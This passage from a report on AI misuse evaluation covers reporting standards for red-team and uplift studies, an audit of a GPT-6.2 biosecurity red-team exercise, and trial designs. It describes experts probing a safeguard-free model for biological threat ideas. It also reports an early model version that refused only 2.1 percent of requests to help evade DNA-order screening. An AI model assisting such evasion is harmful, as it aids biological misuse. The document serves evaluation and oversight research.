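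These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so reporting elsewhere was probably worse. The assessment also leaves out uplift studies and red-team exercises, which still seem to have had no similar assessment and whose results may well be harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that examined developers' model cards, benchmarks are the only evaluations whose published results readers can interpret clearly, because example questions are usually available. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. On that view, readers could clearly interpret the results of less than half of Anthropic's biological evaluations.

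### What can stay secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some material. Test questions and answers could help an attacker, and naming a promising idea can draw attention to it even if the report gives no instructions. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect.

Critics reply that outsiders then have to take the results on trust. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised this objection to Anthropic's claims about cybersecurity. She pointed out that the company gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. In her view, withholding the model even from independent evaluators made it harder for experts to check the claims. Companies in other industries have abused that kind of trust. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Volkswagen,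 which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

The developers' reasons for withholding details apply mainly to an exercise's content (its questions, answers and ideas) and rarely to its method. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many people took part, how long they had or how often the graders agreed. The false-positive rates that Khlaaf wanted are equally harmless. Fear of contaminating training data doesn't justify withholding everything, since a developer can publish one question and keep the rest private.

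Results are harder to classify as safe or unsafe to publish. If organisers report that most novices failed at a particular step until a chatbot helped them, an attacker learns what to ask a chatbot about. Organisers can call the steps A, B and C, publish the number of people who passed each, and tell a reviewer what the letters stand for. Readers can then check the arithmetic and see whether AI helped at one step or several.

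Confidential review can cover much of what remains. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for an outside review of one section of its February 2026 Risk Report (METR, 2026). METR published its assessment, explained how it had carried out the review, and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence readers couldn't see. The section was about AI that automates research, not about misuse, but the same arrangement could work for a red-team exercise.

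However, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer of a misuse exercise should check this, because otherwise a company could withhold embarrassing results by calling them dangerous, and nobody would be in a position to object.

STREAM recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. The statement is most useful when it lists what the body checked, as in "We read all 12 tasks, confirmed that the organisers set the pass mark before the first session, and recalculated the success rates." Readers can then infer what the body didn't check, which they couldn't do from a general statement such as "We reviewed the methodology."

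Readers also need to know who chose and paid the reviewer, and whether the reviewer was free to publish a disagreement. A reviewer that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to be lenient. Government institutes depend less on developers' money, but they may still rely on developers to give them access voluntarily.

### Auditing an exercise in the GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with the model on 17 November, includes a new kind of red-team exercise. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from the model. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for ideas. The table contains an audit of that description.

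| Item | Reported | Missing | Justifiably withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker without specialised knowledge, at an early stage | Resources and persistence | Specific threats |
| Participants | Two leading experts in pandemic science | How OpenAI chose and paid them | Names |
| Model and safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra in a "railfree" version, without biological safeguards | Tools available | None |
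| Comparison | None | Results with an earlier model or the internet alone | None |
| Time | None | Hours worked and number of attempts | None |
| Task | Eliciting sensitive information with minimal prompts | Number of topics | Prompts and answers |
| Scoring | The experts' overall verdict | Standard for success, and whether the experts agreed | The ideas they judged |
| Plan | Described as a pilot | Any result that would have caused concern | None |
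| Control of publication | Verdict quoted from the experts' internal report | Whether they could publish or correct it | The full report |

OpenAI explains that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts, answers and ideas, but not the hours spent, the number of attempts or the standard for success. Without these, readers will find the verdict hard to use. The experts found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats, but readers can't tell whether they spent an afternoon or a month on it. If each of the two experts counts as one independent attempt, their failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 78 percent.

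The experts came from outside OpenAI, which makes their verdict more credible than a company's opinion of its own model, but OpenAI chose which of their sentences to publish. OpenAI also reports that nobody shared details beyond the testing group. This protected the information, but it leaves readers without a statement from an independent reviewer.

OpenAI reported some of its other evaluations more usefully. It said that its test of whether the model can predict the outcome of experiments used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. It also said that it did not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift in its simulation of laboratory work. Readers might otherwise have assumed that the model had stayed below such a threshold.

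SecureBio's separate report on the same model shows why the exact version and safeguards matter. SecureBio tested how often the model refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders. An early version without the outer layer of filters refused only 2.1 percent of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with full production safeguards also refused them all. These versions were all called GPT-6.2 Astra, so the claim that "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was true of only some of them.

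SecureBio also states that it chose its own methods, with suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the model to perform at its best. It reports that it received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI therefore had 18 days to respond to the early findings before it released the model, but only four days to consider the final report.

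### A checklist for reports

| Item | What to publish | What may stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | The claim under test, and the attacker's skill, resources and general route | Specific agents, targets and methods |
| Participants | Number, skills, recruitment, screening, pay and AI experience | Names |
| AI system | Exact version, dates of use, tools, training and safeguards | Prompts that defeated safeguards |
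| Control group | Permitted tools, measures against AI use and known breaches | Nothing |
| Time | Working hours and calendar days | Nothing |
| Tasks | Type, number, reason for choosing them and one example | Full tasks and dangerous parts of the example |
| Scoring | Pass mark, graders' expertise, blinding and agreement | Answer key |
| Plan | Date and place of registration, main outcome, result that would cause concern, and reasoning behind the sample size | Task descriptions, deposited with a reviewer |
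| Results | Successes and totals for each group, difference and ratio with intervals, and the best performance | Names of the steps, replaced by letters |
| Dropouts and deviations | Numbers and reasons for each group, and every change with its date | Personal details |
| Interests | Funders, employers, and anyone who could edit, delay or block publication | Nothing |
| Outside review | Who chose and paid the reviewer, what it saw and checked, and any disagreement | The sensitive material itself |
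| Decision | How the result affected the release, time available to interpret it, internal dissent, and what would have changed the decision | Details of safeguards that attackers could exploit |

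## Repeating exercises and improving their design

Even a fully reported exercise may have produced a fluke. To check, researchers have to reanalyse the same data or run another study. People call both replication, but what they show depends on what the second team keeps the same.

### What a follow-up can show

The easiest follow-up is to reanalyse the original data. If a second team codes and analyses the data independently and reaches the same conclusion, the result doesn't depend on the first team's analytic choices. It could still be due to chance, because both analyses use the same participants. If the conclusions differ, the data supported less than readers thought. For instance, Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the cloning task in the Active Site trial, which changed the explanation for novices' failures but not the number who succeeded.

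Repeating a study with the same model and new participants tests whether chance or local conditions produced the first result. If the studies are small, disagreement between them is hard to interpret. Suppose AI nearly doubles the success rate, and two trials the size of Active Site's each have a 36 percent chance of detecting that. The chance that exactly one of them finds a significant effect is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or 46 percent, so the trials would often seem to contradict each other even though AI's effect was the same in both. There is another 41 percent chance that both would miss the effect. Researchers should therefore compare the two estimates and their uncertainty intervals, not whether each result was significant.

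AI's true effect can also vary between studies because people and settings differ. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an online reanalysis, estimates what repeats would find if the effect varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Even with no progress in AI, the 95 percent range runs from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. A repeat that found a large speed-up would therefore not prove that the first trial was wrong.

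AI developers and regulators usually want to repeat an exercise with a newer model, but a different result may have causes other than the model. METR (2026) ran into this problem in its second trial of software developers, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten participants from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new participants took an estimated 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

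The change may come partly from who took part and which tasks they submitted, as well as from better AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks the missing people and tasks were ones that AI would have helped a lot, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. METR calls the data very weak evidence for how much the effect has grown.

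A repeat that tests a new model has to include the old one too, to separate the effect of the model from other changes since the first study. The gap between people who use the old and new models at the same time estimates that effect, while any change in the old model's results since the first study reflects new participants, changed conditions or chance. Without the old model, an uplift that stays at 10 percentage points could mean that the new model is no better than the old one, or that it is much better but the control group has improved by the same amount.

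Researchers can also test the same claim with different tasks. If the results agree, the claim holds for more than one task, but if they differ, it may need narrowing. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette (2026)* makes this kind of comparison between the Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study. However, the teams did not design their studies to be compared, so the studies differed in more than their tasks.

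### Why nobody has repeated a misuse study

No one seems to have published a repeat of a misuse uplift study with new participants, using either the original model or a newer one. Anthropic has run new versions of its planning exercises with newer models, but it changed the conditions, and its crop-disease exercises had no control group. AI agents have attempted the hacking challenges from the RAND trial, but they worked alone, so the retest didn't measure uplift.

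One obstacle to repeating an exercise is that the models it used can become unavailable. RAND's 2024 study used two chatbots from the summer of 2023 and didn't name them, so outsiders don't know which models to ask for. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 study used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and only OpenAI could make that version available again.

Secret tasks also make exercises harder to repeat. A second team can't reuse tasks it hasn't seen. If it writes its own to test the same claim and gets a different result, the difference could come from the tasks, the people or chance.

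Participants also change. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with language models. Finding people for a control group that works without AI is a growing problem too. The Active Site team excluded anyone who refused random assignment. If more novices come to depend on chatbots, that rule will exclude more of them, and the remaining participants will be unusually willing to work without AI.

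Another interviewee described reviewers who ask why a study didn't test some other model, as if the study were a benchmark that researchers could simply rerun. Testing each extra model requires new participants, which may not be realistic.

### Remedies from 16 practitioners

Paskov and colleagues give the broadest account of these problems, based on interviews with 16 people who had experience running human uplift studies. They approached 53 people and held the interviews in July and August 2025. Most interviewees worked at universities or independent research institutions, and 14 were at American institutions. Only one came from an AI company, despite repeated invitations.

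The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them mainly on biology. Seven of the 16 examined worst-case misuse in some way, and all but one were randomized trials. They ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

Two researchers coded each transcript separately, and the team grouped what they found into nine challenges:

- choosing tasks that represent the real activity
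- defining the control group
- recruiting the right people
- differences in participants' skill with AI
- models that change during a study
- contamination and spillover between groups
- participants' expectations of AI
- incomplete documentation
- interpreting results for later models and times

Paskov and colleagues also rated how specific each challenge is to language models. They gave the highest rating only to the problem of models changing during a study. A drug's formula doesn't change during a trial, so medicine offers little guidance here. Recruitment is a familiar difficulty, and researchers can largely handle it with established methods.

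The interviewees proposed nine solutions. Few of them have had a full test in misuse research.

| Solution | What it involves | Status in misuse research |
|---|---|---|
| Shared task libraries | Several organisations build and test tasks that all can use | Partly tried. The Scale AI and SecureBio study reused existing question sets, but laboratory tasks have no shared library. |
| Agreed controls and baselines | Standard definitions of what the comparison group may use | Proposed |
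| Levelling AI skill | Measuring skill, balancing it across groups or training participants | Partly tried. The Active Site team gave its AI group four hours of training. |
| Frozen model versions | Developers keep one identifiable version available | Proposed as a general service |
| Contamination checks | Separate rooms, restricted devices, monitoring and amnesties | Tried in part by the Active Site team |
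| Natural experiments | Comparing people who get access at different times | Apparently tried only outside misuse research |
| AI-assisted research methods | For example, agents try the tasks before people do | Proposed. Agents attempted RAND's hacking challenges only after the human trial. |
| Post hoc analysis | Studying logs and adjusting for dropouts or rule-breaking | Tried on the Active Site data |
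| Advisory boards and tiered access | Reviewers see more detail than the public | Tried by METR and Anthropic for a different risk |

Natural experiments avoid the need to recruit a control group. *Pipeline Mag's A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged (2026)* describes one, though the article is AI-written and so only weak evidence. A US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and Yining Hua of Harvard found that the amount of code developers got accepted barely changed. This method needs outcomes that occur often, and biological attacks are too rare for a few weeks without a model to reveal any effect.

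Agents are cheap enough to run that researchers can use them to try out tasks before every study. Anthropic did something similar in the opposite order in a robotics exercise. Teams of employees first operated a robot dog with or without Claude, and the company later gave Claude most of the same steps to do alone. The company had to leave out the step with a handheld controller, which shows why agents can't replace people on physical tasks.

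Paskov and colleagues left statistical conclusion validity off the list because interviewees' problems concerned what a study measures and how far its results generalize, not statistical estimation. None of the nine solutions is simply to recruit more people, although half of the studies had 110 participants or fewer.

### What four of the remedies cost

A shared task library would help teams estimate how often novices succeed without AI. A bad guess about that rate undermined the Active Site trial. Once several teams have used a task, later teams know roughly how many participants they need. Interviewees expected large economies of scale. One suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a study starts, how well its tasks represent the real activity and what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this for the Active Site trial.

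Someone has to fund a task library that others use for free. Sharing the tasks more widely also makes leaks more likely, and leaked tasks can end up in models' training data or in search results. If every team tests the same route to an attack, ten studies can reach the same conclusion and all miss a different route that AI makes easier.

Using the same control conditions across studies would remove one misleading source of disagreement between their results. If one study blocks AI summaries in the control group's search results and another allows them, the second will usually report less uplift, even if the chatbot groups in both studies do equally well. Paskov and colleagues suggest using "control" for the comparison group within a study and "baseline" for the reference point used to compare studies.

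A standard control may not suit the decision at hand, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Teams can add a second control chosen for that decision, but they then need another group of participants.

Freezing a model puts most of the cost on its developer, which must keep computers and staff assigned to a product it may have stopped selling. Researchers would also depend on the developer's goodwill, and results for an obsolete version are less useful for the next release. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep their own copy instead. If every trial included a group using the same open-weight model, researchers would have a fixed point of comparison that no company could withdraw.

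Contamination checks require spending on devices, rooms and supervision, and they make the setting less like ordinary life. They matter even more when researchers compare studies. If more of the control group cheats in one study than in another, the two studies will report different uplifts even if AI's true effect is the same. Some interviewees suggested keeping the groups separate by having them attend at different times, but this can create a new problem if the sessions differ in staff, equipment or model version.

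### Trials every six months

Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, argues in his post for METR that a rigorous trial can't fit between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later, each covering several models. Developers would keep using benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show whether benchmark results still reflect what people can do.

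A series of trials would also build up data. Five trials the size of Active Site's would enrol 765 people, more than the 700 needed to detect a doubling from a success rate of 6.6 percent. But if the trials started six months apart, the pooled result would average the effects of two years of models, which could hide a large effect of the latest one. Unless analysts model how the effect changes over time, each trial must still be big enough to be useful by itself.

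When decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial, in which researchers keep recruiting people and observe how they perform as new models come out. Organisers would have to compare people using a model only with controls who joined at about the same time. Suppose 10 percent of controls succeed in the first half of the year and 16 percent of an equally large group succeed in the second, because ordinary search has improved. If 22 percent of people using a model released in July succeed, its uplift over the July-to-December controls is 6 percentage points. Compared with the whole year's controls, who average 13 percent, the uplift would appear to be 9 points.

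Righetti says his schedule suits only releases that a developer can largely reverse, and only if the possible harm before the next trial is tolerable. He also says the Active Site trial directly tested only one threat model, novices doing laboratory work. In his view, trials of whether AI helps expert teams create something new would be much harder, because experts are scarce, success is hard to define and the research needs closer oversight.

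He also warns that trials may underestimate what attackers could do once they have learned to use a model and outside developers have built tools for it. Running trials more often doesn't solve this, because each one would still test new models too early.

Staffing would be difficult too. Righetti expects later trials to take less time than the first, but each team would still have to teach novices to use new models and search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice. As far as published work shows, nobody has yet started a twice-yearly series or a continuous trial on misuse.

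### Comparing two models without a no-AI group

After having trouble with developers who wouldn't work without AI, METR tried a design in which everyone has it. *METR's Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task (2026)* describes a pilot from November 2026 in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model.

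In a METR pilot on AI research rather than misuse, people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note.

Comparing each model with its successor gives people who rely on AI less reason to refuse to take part, and participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. Control participants have no ban on AI to break, although they could still use the wrong model. Both groups may also have similar expectations, unless they know which model is newer. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an online essay, favours this design partly because researchers can easily create new tasks for it. To measure human performance without AI, the essay suggests reusing old data on how long people took to complete tasks, but notes that AI can now do many of those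 tasks alone.

A trial that compares a new model only with an old one, without an internet-only group, can't show how much either model adds to the risk of misuse. Suppose 40 percent of novices complete a proxy for a dangerous task with the old model and 42 percent with the new one. If 38 percent would succeed with the internet alone, neither model adds much, but if only 5 percent would, both are a serious danger.

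Researchers could estimate the total uplift by linking trials that each compare a model with the one before it, but the errors accumulate. If each trial estimates a ratio to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a chain of five independent trials gives the total only to within a factor of 1.5^√5, or about 2.5. This calculation assumes the participants and tasks stay comparable throughout.

The speed-up of 1.8 also applies only to the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. It could be smaller for an easier target, or larger for one that people can barely reach with the older model. And a fixed task leaves out the possibility that an attacker with a better model would abandon the route that the organisers chose. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and shows that these can differ widely when people switch tasks.

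### Testing several models and looking early

A multi-arm trial compares several treatments with one shared control group. Misuse researchers have used this design on a small scale. RAND's 2024 study compared two chatbots with an internet-only group, and Anthropic's 2025 trial compared two models with a control group. In a sequential trial, organisers analyse the results at planned points and can stop early if the evidence is strong. No published misuse study seems to have used a sequential design.

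Suppose 20 percent of novices can complete a two-day planning task with the internet alone, and organisers want a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent. In a combined design, they could recruit two waves of 168 people and randomly divide each wave into three groups.

| Group | Tools | People in first wave | Total after second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Internet with AI features blocked | 56 | 112 |
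| B | Internet and a leading model already on sale | 56 | 112 |
| C | Internet and the new model | 56 | 112 |

The organisers compare B with A and C with A after each of the two waves, which makes four tests. Testing a single comparison at the usual 5 percent threshold both halfway and at the end would raise its chance of a false positive to about 8 percent. The organisers therefore split the 5 percent across the four tests, using a threshold of 0.5 percent for each comparison halfway and 2 percent for each at the end.

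For a 2 percent threshold, *z*α is 2.054, and the formula for comparing success rates gives:

*n* = (2.054 + 1.282)² × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.20² ≈ 112 per group

The whole trial needs 336 people. Two separate trials with the same thresholds, each with its own control group, would need 448. The early look adds only 18 people, because the three-group trial would need 318 if the organisers tested only at the end.

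After the first wave, an independent statistician checks the results so that the organisers don't learn which group is ahead. If 11 of the 56 people in group A have succeeded, about 25 of the 56 in group C would have to succeed to pass the early threshold. If the new model really doubles the success rate, there is roughly a 40 percent chance of passing it. If the results pass, the statistician can tell the developer without waiting for the second wave, but the early estimate would probably be too high because of the winner's curse.

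Stopping early because AI seems to make no difference would be a mistake if the aim is to show that the model is safe. If 11 of 56 people succeed in each group, the 90 percent confidence interval for the uplift still reaches 12 percentage points. If the same rates continued in the second wave, the upper limit would fall to about 9.

The design is weaker for comparing the two models. If 30 percent of participants succeed with the older model and 40 percent with the new one, the trial would detect the difference less than half the time, even at an uncorrected 5 percent significance threshold. The design also suits short tasks better than long ones. With an eight-week laboratory task, the second wave couldn't start until the first had finished, so the trial would last about four months, and new models would probably appear before it ended.

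Organisers could turn this layout into a continuous trial. In each new round, the model from group C would move to group B, the latest release would go to group C, and group A would still use only the internet. Every model would then appear in two rounds, and comparisons with group A would reveal any gradual rise that comparisons between successive models would miss. But the organisers would have to recruit 112 people for group A every round, and METR's experience with developers suggests that recruitment could become the hardest part.
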